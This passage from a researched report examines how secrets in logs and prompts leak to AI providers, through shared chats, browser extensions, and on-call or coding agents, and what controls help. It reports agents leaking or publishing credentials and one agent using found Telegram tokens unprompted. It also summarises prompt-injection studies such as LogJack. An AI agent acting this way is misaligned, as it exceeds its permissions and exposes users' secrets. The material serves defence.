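OpenRouter responded on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company removed three providers from its service and took 125 endpoints off its list of ZDR options. An endpoint is one provider's connection to one model, so a single provider can account for several of the 125. OpenRouter removed some endpoints from the list because the researchers had flagged their providers, and others as a precaution. It notified all customers who might have been affected.

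OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. That is consistent with what Dragos reported, but customers' prompts can leak without a breach of the router. OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continuously, check whether providers forward requests elsewhere, and require evidence before it puts an endpoint back on the ZDR list.

OpenRouter did not name the three providers it had removed, Dragos did not name the three that were breached, and neither company has said whether they are the same three. Several providers have since described their own incidents. The table also includes NEAR AI, which published its *Security Incident Report* (2026) ten days before Dragos's study and isn't on OpenRouter's list of notices. The last column is a judgement based on how each incident happened.

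| Provider | Requests affected | What outsiders could read | Would not storing prompts have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Mainly 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July; three models | Saved samples of customers' prompts | Yes |
| Phala | 21 October to 8 November; one DeepSeek model, through OpenRouter | Requests while a server was processing them | No |
| NEAR AI | 8 November; one server | Requests while the server was processing them, including "confidential" ones | No |
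| Novita | Some requests to MiniMax models; no dates given | Requests that a routing error sent on to MiniMax | Only if MiniMax had not stored them either |

Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and kept them in a private online repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects published a credential that opened the repository. An outsider used the credential to download the samples and then tested secrets found in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Five of the secrets in the samples were researchers' decoys.

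The Together AI incident is the closest thing to a documented theft of real customers' secrets from prompts. Together AI's *Security event* confirms that the affected prompts came from customers of its ordinary inference service. The reports don't say how many real credentials were in the samples or whether any still worked, and don't identify a customer whose systems the outsider got into. Together has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts.

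In the breach at Phala, by contrast, an attacker took over a server that Phala was using for customers' requests without its full security protections. Anyone who sent the sample log to that server during those 18 days should assume that the attacker has it, even if Phala itself stored nothing. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, has likewise told its customers to treat any secret they sent to three of those models as exposed.

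### How well other evidence supports Dragos

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) and the reports by The Hacker News and KBY Technologies are all based on Dragos's post, so their agreement on the dates, the couple of hundred keys and the tens of thousands of API calls shows only that the reporters copied it accurately. Ars Technica also accepted the findings. Its post, which South_American (2026) shared in the forum thread *AI Prompts Leaked All over*, warned that keeping secrets in prompts private would be daunting and was unlikely to get easier soon.

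The companies' own statements are better evidence, because these companies had reason to play the problem down. Together found decoys in the files that an outsider had downloaded. Its dates fit the earliest breach Dragos described, so Together is probably one of the three. Phala's dates overlap with the late-October theft, but this may be a coincidence, since little is known about that theft. MiniMax does not dispute that the links were opened, only what that meant. OpenRouter dropped three suppliers because of what it had seen.

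The evidence for the marketplace finding is weaker. Neither the marketplace nor the sellers have been named, and the only outside confirmation is the router's assurance, passed on by Dragos, that it stopped forwarding traffic. Dragos also sells security services and recommends that companies plant their own canaries, so it benefits from the attention. None of this is a reason to doubt that the planted keys were used, but outsiders can't check how common the behaviour is.

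### Large labs' own services

The study is much less informative about engineers who paste logs into ChatGPT or Claude on the AI company's own website, without a router or reseller. Dragos named no companies, so it is unclear which large labs' services it tested directly, how many prompts it sent to each, or whether any of those prompts went through a business account.

The only specific finding about a direct service concerns a large American provider's search service. Dragos sent it a single request, and the provider was still visiting the secret link more than two months later. One visit would be normal, because a search service has to open web pages, but the later visits mean that the provider had kept the link. An engineer who pastes a private address into an assistant with web search may therefore be giving it to a crawler as well as a model.

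No report describes anyone stealing and using a planted credential that Dragos had sent directly to a large lab. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't give an upper limit on the risk without the number of prompts. Even a large number would leave gaps. For example, if Dragos had sent a lab 100,000 prompts in September, it could not have used them to detect an attacker who copied traffic for a few hours in October.

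Moore thinks customers who don't run a model themselves are least exposed if they buy directly from a leading provider, but warns that the provider could still be breached or share data under an agreement. That seems right, since fewer companies receive the text. McDaniel writes that every employee with an AI assistant is "one paste away" from supplying the thieves. That is a fair description of employees whose assistant sends prompts through a cheap reseller, but the study doesn't support it for those with a direct account at a large lab.

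A well-known company that sells an AI assistant may not run the model itself. In November 2026, the inference provider Fireworks AI disclosed its second security incident, which exposed customer data and some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in a popular app for notes and documents (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*). Many of the Notion customers who typed those chats had probably never heard of Fireworks. An on-call team that asks the assistant in its notes app to summarise a log may also be sending that log to a provider it didn't choose.

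## By what other routes can a chat reach outsiders?

Outsiders have read real credentials in chats that users shared through public links and in agent transcripts that developers published. The evidence is strongest for these two routes. Browser extensions have copied far more conversations, but nobody has shown what became of the credentials in them. One provider left a database of chats open to the internet, and a stolen account probably explains another well-known leak. The evidence is weakest for a model repeating a credential from one user's chat to another user. Researchers have extracted other kinds of training text from models, but nobody seems to have documented a case of this.

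Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary use of AI. The stolen-account case is closer to incident response because it involved someone troubleshooting a pharmacy's software. The findings on extensions and the open database come mostly from companies that sell security products.

### Shared links

Most chat assistants have a share button that copies a conversation to a web page that anyone with the address can read. An engineer might use the button to update a colleague during an outage. If the chat began with the sample log, the page would show all ten lines.

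In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT's share window had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Smaller, lighter text underneath explained that the chat could then appear in search results, according to press coverage quoted in a mailing-list thread, David's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (2025). Users had to choose a chat to share and then tick the box. OpenAI first defended the wording as clear enough, but by 1 August it had removed the option. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the option a "short-lived experiment", according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025), and conceded that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

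Fortune (2025) reported more than 4,500 conversations in Google's results. According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, a researcher then collected far more, some containing what appeared to be confidential contracts. An article archived by the AI Incident Database describes how a simple Google search found dozens of chats exposing API keys, internal documents and the addresses of unreleased websites. The article does not mention whether anyone used the keys.

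Other providers have had similar trouble. In 2023, Google had to keep shared chats from Bard, its assistant at the time, out of its own search results. Chats with Grok, xAI's assistant, appeared there in August 2025, and Claude chats appeared in 2025 and again in July 2026. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the 2026 chats contained keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with such a key can spend the money in the wallet. The owner can't revoke the key and can only move the money to a new wallet before someone else takes it.

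Claude had no box to tick. TechSpot noted that users were told "anyone with the link" could see a shared chat but got no clear warning about search engines. Anthropic said search engines could find a link only if somebody had posted it publicly, for example on a forum.

Anthropic had also tried to keep shared chats out of search results, but its two precautions conflicted, according to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*. Anthropic's site instructed search engines not to open shared chats, and each shared page carried a second instruction not to list it. Google's software followed the first instruction, so it never read the second. Google can still list an address it finds on another site without opening the page. Search Engine Journal checked on 27 July, after the chats had disappeared from the results, and couldn't confirm that the second instruction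 was there when Google first listed them. But Anthropic was already relying on blocking in 2025, when it told Forbes that it kept search engines' software off its site, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*.

If Anthropic is right about how Google found the links, a link that an engineer posts in the team's private channel is fairly safe from search engines, although anyone who later gets into the channel can open it. Posting the link in a public bug report is much riskier. Claude's "artifacts", the documents and small apps people make with it, have their own public links. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) mentions diagrams of companies' cloud systems among the artifacts that Google still listed on 27 July.

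Removing a chat from Google's results doesn't take the page offline. When Nolan's article appeared, many of the Claude links still worked for anyone who had them. Users can switch off a shared chat in Claude's privacy settings, but they have to unpublish any artifact separately.

### Published agent transcripts

Developers sometimes publish transcripts of an agent's messages and commands so that others can check or continue the work. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) examined 6,708 such transcripts from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The transcripts included the models' hidden reasoning, the notes a model writes before it answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt these notes, so the developers who published them couldn't read them, but the researchers found a way to.

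The researchers recovered 182 credentials. Some came from tests of AI models that used invented identities, but the genuine sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. About one transcript in 20 had at least one sensitive item in its hidden reasoning. The researchers used a language model for the labelling, then deleted the secrets and did not report how many still worked.

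In the genuine sessions, 64 of the 704 sensitive items were missing from the visible chat. Users may have deleted some of them from the text before publishing, and the assistant may have drawn others from facts it had saved about the user. One frequent cause was a request to clean up the session. The model listed the secrets in its hidden notes to work out what to remove, and those notes were then published with the rest of the session. The other 640 items were at least partly visible in the chat, so anyone could have found them without breaking the encryption.

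All three companies acknowledged the researchers' report, and the technique then stopped working. Panfilov and colleagues still recommend removing the encrypted notes before publishing a transcript from any session that handled private data.

One pasted key can also appear many times in a transcript. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a safer way to record agents' work, examined five months of one developer's transcripts. Of 45 sessions, 16 contained strings that looked like credentials. Only 44 of the 1,326 records with such strings were the developer's own prompts. The rest were the agent's messages and details of commands it ran, so cleaning only the prompts before publishing would have missed nearly all of them. Five tokens that were almost certainly real appeared in 208 records, or about 40 each. This is one person's data, so the share of sessions affected may be unusual.

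### Browser extensions and trackers

Koi, which sells protection against harmful browser extensions, found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that hides a user's internet address, was copying its users' AI chats. The extension had more than six million users in Google's Chrome store alone.

An update to Urban VPN's browser extension on 9 July 2025 added code that ran whenever the user opened one of ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The code intercepted each prompt and answer as it passed between the page and the AI company, and sent a copy to Urban VPN's servers, even when the VPN was off. Browsers normally install extension updates automatically, so existing users got the new code without choosing it. The only way to stop the copying was to uninstall the extension.

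Koi found the same code in the publisher's other extensions, including an ad blocker. Together they had just over eight million users in the Chrome and Microsoft Edge stores, although some of those people may never have opened an AI service. Most of the extensions had a "Featured" badge, which Google gives only after a review.

The publisher is affiliated with a data broker, and its privacy policy disclosed that it collected AI prompts and shared them for "marketing analytics purposes". Marketing companies would have received any database password in those prompts, though they have little use for one. Koi worked mainly from the extension's code and the publisher's policies, which show what data the extension collected but not who read it. Koi reports no case of anyone using a stolen credential.

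Other extensions were more plainly malicious. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised*, also from a security vendor, describes two that imitated a genuine AI sidebar and sent users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to an outside server every 30 minutes. They also sent the address of every open tab, which during an outage could include the company's internal dashboards. People had downloaded them more than 900,000 times. Both are now gone from Chrome's store, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* reported a similar case, involving an extension with about 100,000 users that promised to improve their prompts.

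Zero data retention doesn't help here, because these extensions copy the text in the engineer's browser.

Chat websites can also contain trackers, pieces of code from advertising and analytics companies that report what visitors do. For *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chat platforms in May 2026 by typing the same kinds of question into each and recording where the browser sent data. On 21 of them, trackers received the title of the conversation, and on nine they received the user's exact words. Of the 13 general-purpose platforms that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address.

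The titles leak because trackers normally read page titles, for example to learn which article someone has opened on a news site. A chat assistant generates a title from the user's question, and the tracker collects that too. A title such as "Checkout database out of connections" would reveal to an advertising company that the shop was in trouble, but it contains no password. The nine platforms that leaked whole prompts are a greater concern. The researchers asked about things like the weather and dentists, so they didn't test what a tracker would do with a long log. They also left out coding assistants and paid business products.

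In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied nine AI services and found that some put no access control on conversation links. A tracker that received such a link could open it and read the whole chat, not just what it collected from the page. This isn't evidence that an advertising company has searched chats for passwords.

### DeepSeek's open database

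In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could query without a password. They found it within minutes of starting to look. One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and API keys in plain text. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, though this doesn't show how long the database had been open.

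DeepSeek's systems had written chats into their own operational logs, which is much the same mistake that put the checkout service's keys in the shop's sample log. If an engineer had pasted the sample log into DeepSeek's chatbot that month, DeepSeek's systems might have copied it into those logs, which were open to everyone.

Wiz's account doesn't make clear whether the API keys were DeepSeek's own or had come from users' chats. Wiz looked only far enough to establish what the database contained, and DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz got in touch. Nobody has reported that anyone else found the database first, but Wiz's researchers found it within minutes, so thieves could have found it too.

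### The pharmacy passwords

In January 2024, ChatGPT user Chase Whiteside returned from a short break and found other people's conversations in his history. In one, an angry pharmacy employee seemed to be troubleshooting a prescription-drug portal and had included several usernames and passwords for its support system. The chat also included the software's name and the store number.

OpenAI investigated unfamiliar conversations in a user's ChatGPT history and concluded that someone had taken over the account, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover* (2024). At first it had looked as though ChatGPT had mixed up its users. The account's owner, Whiteside, lived in Brooklyn, but OpenAI found logins from Sri Lanka at about the time the conversations were created. OpenAI said this resembled other cases in which a group pools accounts to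 give people free access to ChatGPT.

If OpenAI is right, the pharmacy employee was using a stranger's account, perhaps unknowingly, and the account's owner could read everything. People usually tell the story the other way around. That possibility is a reason to be wary of unofficial websites that offer free use of a paid assistant.

Whiteside doubted the explanation. He had a nine-character password that he used elsewhere only for a Microsoft account, and the conversations had all appeared at once. He couldn't check because ChatGPT did not then show users their recent logins, and it didn't offer two-factor authentication either. OpenAI had an interest in blaming a stolen password, but only it could see the login records, and its explanation is detailed enough to be fairly convincing.

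The more obvious danger is that a thief signs in to an engineer's account and reads old chats. The pharmacy case confirms that people leave passwords in their chat history while troubleshooting, but it doesn't show that thieves search for them there.

### Can a model repeat a pasted key to a stranger?

A model could output a pasted key to an outsider only if the provider had trained it on the chat and the model had memorised the key. Whether the provider trains on a chat depends on the account and its settings.

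During training, a model predicts each token in a passage from the ones before it. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. A model can predict much of ordinary prose from its patterns without storing any particular sentence, but a random key has no pattern to learn. An AWS secret key has 40 characters with 64 possibilities for each, so a model that produces a real one has almost certainly memorised it.

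A string that appears once in the training data changes the numbers very little, and training on other text can undo the change. Each repetition pushes the numbers in the same direction. Programming guides all over the web have copied the sample log's dummy AWS key, so many models can probably reproduce it. The database address containing `autumn26` would appear only in the shop's own material.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that, on average, models generated a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

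Early studies showed that models can memorise secrets. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues trained a small model on emails from the energy company Enron and extracted credit card and social security numbers from it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One was an 87-character string that appeared ten times in the training data, all in one document. Logs can contain similar repetition, because a program that keeps restarting can print the same key hundreds of times in one file.

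In November 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal email addresses, phone numbers and other private details from its training data, as Ars Technica noted in its article on the pharmacy passwords. They identified memorised text by comparing ChatGPT's output with large collections of public web pages, so they would not have recognised a private chat if ChatGPT had produced one.

More recent work shows that large models can memorise whole books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that a model from Meta had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got most of the same novel out of some commercial assistants, so providers' safeguards don't reliably stop a model from reciting what it has memorised.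 But the web contains many copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it, and the researchers could prompt a model with the book's opening words. A stranger trying to extract the shop's password would be looking for text that appeared rarely, if at all, in the model's training data, and wouldn't know what came before it.

None of these studies extracted a credential from another user's chat with an assistant. In the closest test, Carlini, Liu and colleagues examined Google's Smart Compose, which suggests text in Gmail and was trained on users' emails. They added an invented secret phrase to its training data 10,000 times, and the model still rated other phrases as more likely. This is only partly reassuring, because Smart Compose was much smaller than today's assistants and larger models memorise more.

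The known explanations for people seeing strangers' chats in ChatGPT don't involve memorisation. OpenAI traced the pharmacy passwords to a stolen account. In March 2023, a fault in the website showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix it.

A rare leak through a model could still go unnoticed, because assistants invent realistic-looking keys and someone shown a real one would have no reason to think it was real unless they tried it. A provider could test for leaks by adding made-up secrets to the chats it trains on and checking whether the finished model repeats them, as the Smart Compose researchers did.

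## What changes when the assistant reads the logs itself?

An engineer can look at a log before pasting it, but an agent fetches logs, files and settings by itself, so a password can reach an AI provider before anyone at the company has seen it. The agent's software then usually sends the same text again at every later step. One proposed remedy keeps the agent's own keys in a separate service, which protects those keys but doesn't remove a password already in the log.

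Companies that sell on-call agents describe in some detail how the agents work, but nobody has published a count of the credentials they pick up during outages. The available measurements come from ordinary programming and laboratory tests.

### Agents built for on-call work

Datadog sells monitoring software and an agent that works with it. According to the product page, *Bits AI SRE*, the agent investigates every alert as soon as it fires. If the shop's checkout failed at two in the morning, the agent could have read the sample log before the on-call engineer got out of bed.

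AWS sells a similar product, AWS DevOps Agent. AWS says that during an incident the agent works out how the customer's systems fit together, compares logs with measurements, reviews recent changes, and then tests possible causes. Google's handbook describes much the same process for human engineers. AWS re:Post's *Faster resolution with AWS DevOps Agent in the Support Center Console* adds that the agent inspects the configuration of the customer's cloud resources and the history of commands sent to them. AWS says the agent can also read logs from Datadog, Splunk and other monitoring products that the customer has connected.

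Both companies let customers restrict access. An AWS customer sets up an "agent space", which determines the accounts the agent can query, the outside products it can use and the people who can see its investigations. AWS advises customers to grant only the read-only permissions that an investigation needs. Datadog has a separate permission for using the chat version of its agent. Datadog's *Bits Chat* notes that this permission is on by default for all three standard roles, including Read Only.

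An agent with read-only access can't delete a server, but it can still leak a password it reads. Requiring human approval for fixes doesn't prevent this, because the agent has already read the logs by the time it suggests a fix. Datadog recommends this kind of approval for banks and other security-critical customers, according to heise online's *Datadog expands observability platform to autonomous AI team colleague*.

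Masking, which replaces sensitive strings before the model receives them, would help more. AWS publishes a short list of security controls for customers who start the agent from a support case. The list includes isolation between accounts, encryption and limits on what the agent can change, but not masking.

*Datadog Bits AI Agent Security Risks*, a rating by Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, says Datadog's scanner detects sensitive data but doesn't block the agent's output by default. The agent can write to Slack channels, Jira tickets and GitHub, and Adversa AI found no documented redaction of what it writes there. If the agent quoted line 6 of the sample log in its summary, everyone in the incident channel could read `autumn26`.

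Another monitoring company, Dynatrace, does mask personal information in users' prompts before sending them to models hosted by other companies. That should help when an engineer types Dana Reed's email address into a question. A customer would need to test whether it also masks a password in a log that the agent fetched.

Each product can also store what the agent found. AWS keeps a journal that nobody can alter. AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* explains that users with the right permission can read the agent's reasoning steps, actions and the data sources it consulted. If the agent repeated the database password in its reasoning, the shop might be unable to edit it out. Dynatrace may store the results of intermediate tool calls, which could include raw log lines.

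Datadog says in its Slack app directory listing that all data used with language models resides in its own systems and that it never mixes customers' data. A customer that uses Datadog for monitoring has already given it the logs, so asking Datadog's agent about them may expose the logs to fewer new companies than pasting them into ChatGPT would. It is also easier for an administrator to restrict one agent's access once than to check what a hundred engineers paste.

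### How a secret enters an agent's prompt

Suppose the shop's own agent investigates the failing checkout.

1. The software around the model sends it the alert and a list of tools, one of which searches logs.
2. The model replies with a request to use that tool, perhaps for the checkout service's last 200 lines. This request contains no secret.
3. The software runs the search, and the output includes line 6 with `autumn26`.
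4. The software adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model. The provider now has the password.
5. The model asks for another command. The software runs it, adds the new output and sends everything again, including the log.

An assistant that reads a log itself can resend any password in it across many requests without anyone typing. A chat assistant also resends a pasted log, but only when the user asks a follow-up question. Some software shortens or drops old output to save space, so the password may not be in every request.

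Telling the model to avoid secrets can keep it from opening a file whose name suggests passwords, but the model can't check a log for secrets until it has received the log.

Roleke, a developer, wrote a program to record every message that two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, sent to their providers. He then planted realistic secrets in six software projects. When he asked the agents to look around the code and help with the setup, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. That request was likely to make them open configuration files, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in other work. But his small test is more direct evidence than most of the vendors' surveys because he recorded the messages themselves.

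Programmers store working production passwords on their laptops in `.env` files, configuration files that programs read at start-up, because small custom services often have no test version to connect to. *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), a programmer's blog post, gives this reason and calls it naive to expect only test credentials in these files.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's variables instead and leaked live production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. The agent read entire configuration files across ten sessions. Agents often start a new session without remembering the previous one, so a correction in one session may not affect the next unless somebody adds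 it to the agent's standing instructions.

The agent's admission that it leaked the secrets is weak evidence, because a model can write a convincing confession to something it didn't do. A record of the sessions would be much better evidence. TechRadar also filed the story under AI Scout, a product from NordLayer, which benefits when employers worry about agents. A month earlier, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described how AI Scout shows employers their staff's AI tools, prompts and agents.

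The case involved a code review, but an agent could easily do the same during an outage. Missing settings are a common cause of failures, and printing every environment variable is a natural way to look for them. On the shop's server, that command would print both halves of the AWS key from lines 1 and 2.

An agent may also use the credentials it finds. In the forum post *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity complained that it had read a `.env` file, printed the tokens for several Telegram bots in the terminal, and then used them to contact Telegram. This is one person's account, but it matches step 3, because the software would normally have passed the terminal output, including the tokens, to the model.

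Some secrets are in the prompt from the start, because many agents load an instruction file at the start of each session and people sometimes write keys into it for the agent to use. *The New .env*, a study by the security vendor Radware, found database addresses with passwords, AI service keys and payment company keys in such files on public GitHub. In two-thirds of the projects that had leaked a credential this way, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation.

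### Copies that the agent's software saves

Agents often ask permission before running a command. In Claude Code, the developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", and the software saves the approved command, including any password in it, in a settings file. An engineer who chose this option when the agent tested the shop's database connection with the full address from line 6 would leave the password `autumn26` on the laptop after the outage.

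Some developers later publish that file along with their code. Apiiro, which sells software security tools, found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public projects, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Reed (2026) reports in *SecBlog Weekly 011* that Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the settings file in early November and judged that 1,122 of them (1.1%) contained a real secret. Those files held 1,379 different secrets. Reed explains that the 2,539 credentials also include those found in older versions of the files, shared settings and saved agent transcripts.

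More than a third of the secrets give direct access to a database. Apiiro tested none of them, but one organisation it notified confirmed that its key still worked. The 1.1% covers only developers who published the file, and many more presumably have one they never published. Files like these may account for a small part of the higher leak rate that GitGuardian found in commits made with Claude Code.

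An employer that monitors its own agents may create another copy of the sensitive data they read. Grafana Labs sells a monitoring product that stores prompts, answers, tool calls and tool results, though customers can configure what they send to it. Teams that run such a product want this detail for the same reason engineers want DEBUG logs.

### The study of agent skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with program code, that tells an agent how to do a task such as collecting data from websites. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 17,022 skills, a random tenth of the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a large online marketplace.

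The researchers first searched the text and code for signs that a skill handled credentials unsafely, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated test environment containing fake credentials. In three runs, the skill did its advertised job. In three more, the researchers hid hostile instructions in material it read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed problems in 520. They judged 437 of these careless and 83 malicious.

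The paper's best-known percentages have different denominators:

| Published figure | What the researchers counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 520 skills with at least one problem | 17,022 sampled skills |
| 73.5% | 1,007 problems involving printed or logged output | 1,371 problems in careless skills |
| 89.6% | 466 skills that leaked while running | 520 affected skills |

The 73.5% is a share of the 1,007 problems, not of all skills. Those problems were in 352 skills, or about 2% of the sample. Including the 337 problems in malicious skills lowers the share of problems that involve output to 59%.

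Most of the output problems came from debugging code. A developer writing a skill adds a line that prints a token to check that it works, then forgets to delete the line. In an ordinary program, the token appears on the developer's screen, but an agent's software captures everything the skill prints and adds it to the conversation, as in step 4 above. One skill for Google's office software printed both the token that gives access to an account and the token that renews that access.

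The 89.6% is a share of skills, although Chen and colleagues describe it as the share of leaked credentials that are "immediately exploitable". It shows that the leaks occur when a skill runs, without special privileges. The credentials in the test environment were fake, so the figure doesn't show that 89.6% of real keys would have worked. The remaining 54 skills were hardly safer, since their published code contained credentials that anyone could read.

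The paper also attributes those 466 leaks to normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. It classifies 237 of the 520 skills as leaking under attack but in at most one of the three ordinary runs. That leaves 283 skills, or 54%, that leaked in at least two ordinary runs.

Who receives the secret also matters. Of the affected skills, 394 printed the credential in their output, which put it into the model's conversation. The user usually owns that credential, so the new recipients are the AI provider and anyone who can later get the agent to repeat it. Only 68 skills sent credentials to a server that an attacker controlled.

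The study covers one marketplace in February 2026, and its most common leaky skills collected data from websites, so it doesn't show how often on-call agents leak. It does show that printing a secret while debugging, a familiar mistake in ordinary logs, now sends that secret to an AI provider. Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from a command's output before the model receives it, much as a filter can for text a person pastes.

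### Keeping the key in a separate service

Logs can also contain text written by attackers, because a program that rejects a visitor's input often records it in the error message. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in realistic cloud logs. Eight models acting as debugging agents issued those commands word for word in 0% to 86.2% of trials. When instructed to investigate without fixing anything, all but one model did so in less than 2% of trials. Shah didn't test any commercial on-call agent.

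An agent that can read its own keys could reveal them in such an attack. Kenney and colleagues propose that the agent never hold the keys. Their design, which their employer Corvic AI sells, stores each key in a separate service under a named entry called a connector. The connector also records the web address the key is meant for.

Suppose the shop's agent needs to ask the payment company about order 00-48213. The agent's code names the payments connector and makes the request without a key. The service checks that the request is going to the payment company's address, adds the key and forwards the request. The agent receives the answer, and its conversation contains the connector's name but not the key.

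AWS already does something similar for access to clusters, which are groups of servers that run a company's programs. According to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*, the agent gets read-only access through AWS's permission system, so nobody has to give it a long-lived credential. The customer can limit this access to part of a cluster and revoke it later.

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic's service from the position of the agent's code in two experiments on 27 September 2026. They set the pass criteria for 16 checks beforehand, and all 16 passed.

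The most informative check was a request to GitHub. It returned the identity of an account even though the code that made it contained no key, so the service must have added one. The researchers then looked for the key in environment variables, in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials, and in the request as the agent's code had prepared it, but did not find it.

They also sent requests to three websites that repeat whatever they receive, and none returned a key. With the GitHub connector attached, a request to OpenAI failed for lack of a login, as it should have. These results would have meant little without the successful GitHub request, because a service that never added keys would have produced them too.

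A second connector, for an economic data service, failed because it put the key in a request header and the service required it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but during an outage an engineer whose agent can't log in might well paste the key into the chat to get it working.

The study can't show how often the product would fail, because it ran only sixteen checks, chosen by employees of the company that sells the product. Only one connector worked, and the team didn't test a destination that an attacker had taken over or redirects, which send a request on to another address. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the study small.

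The team also used its own judgement to rate eight threats before and after adding the service, with 25 as the worst score. The rating for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. That drop assumes people use the connector, because the service can't stop them from pasting. The rating for a connector with more access than it needs fell only from 20 to 15. The rating for leaks through error messages and monitoring records fell from 16 to 8, but neither experiment tested those leaks.

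The service protects only the keys stored in it. If the shop's agent uses a connector to fetch the checkout log, the key to the logging system stays hidden, but the log still contains the AWS key, the session token and `autumn26`. The agent's software then adds all three to the conversation.

Even a stored key might come back this way, because some servers, when they fail, return an error page that repeats the request, including the login header. The service was never supposed to send the key to any of the three websites in the experiment. A fuller test would make the connector's own destination repeat the request. Kenney and colleagues address the problem only in their advice to companies that deploy agents, which is to remove login headers and cookies from monitoring records and prevent tool output from moving credentials elsewhere.

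The design also doesn't fit every credential in the sample log. Corvic's service adds keys to web requests, but programs don't normally use web requests to connect to a PostgreSQL database like the shop's. The shop would need another component between the agent and the database, or a different product.

Customer records are even harder to keep out of the prompt than keys, because a connector exists to return data. If the agent looks up Dana Reed's order to find out why her payment failed, her details may enter the prompt even if every key stays hidden. The shop can prevent that only by limiting what the connector returns, for instance to the order's status and error code.

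## Which controls stop a secret before the prompt is sent?

The surest way to keep a password out of a prompt is to keep it out of the log, because an engineer can then paste the log unread without exposing the password. If the secret is already in the log, software on the engineer's laptop or in the browser can remove it before the prompt is sent. Such software easily catches long keys in well-known formats, but it often misses short passwords that a person made up. Training, warnings and blocked websites help only if the engineer complies with them.

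Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these controls during an outage. Independent researchers have tested redaction on collections of documents and warnings on ten students. Most of the evidence for data loss prevention (DLP) software comes from its sellers, and hardly anyone has measured how well policies, bans or approved assistants work. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from how each control works.

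| Control | Where it acts | Evidence that it reduces exposure | How it could fail in an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping secrets out of logs | The program that writes the log | No measurement of the effect on prompts | A supplier's product writes the log its own way |
| Written policy and training | The engineer's memory | Indirect, and not encouraging | The engineer skips the check |
| Blocking AI sites | Company computers and network | One reported case, no comparison | The engineer uses a phone or gets an exception |
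| Approved business assistant | The AI provider | Contract terms, no measurement | Staff can't sign in because the login system is down |
| Warning at the moment of sending | The chat page | One independent study of ten students | The engineer clicks through |
| DLP | Browser or network | Mostly sellers' claims | It misses phones and some coding tools |
| Secret scanning | The engineer's machine | Mostly makers' own tests, on code | The engineer turns it off |
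| Automatic redaction | Between the engineer and the model | Independent tests on documents, including some logs | It misses an unusual password or removes a useful detail |

### Cleaning the log at the source

Developers can have a program's logging code replace sensitive values before it writes a line. In the sample log, a rule that blanks any field called `Cookie` would remove the session token from line 4, and deleting the start-up dump would remove both halves of the AWS key. Line 6 needs a separate fix because the password is inside an address that the program copied into an error message. On line 5, the shop could log a customer number instead of Dana Reed's email address, and its staff could still look her up.

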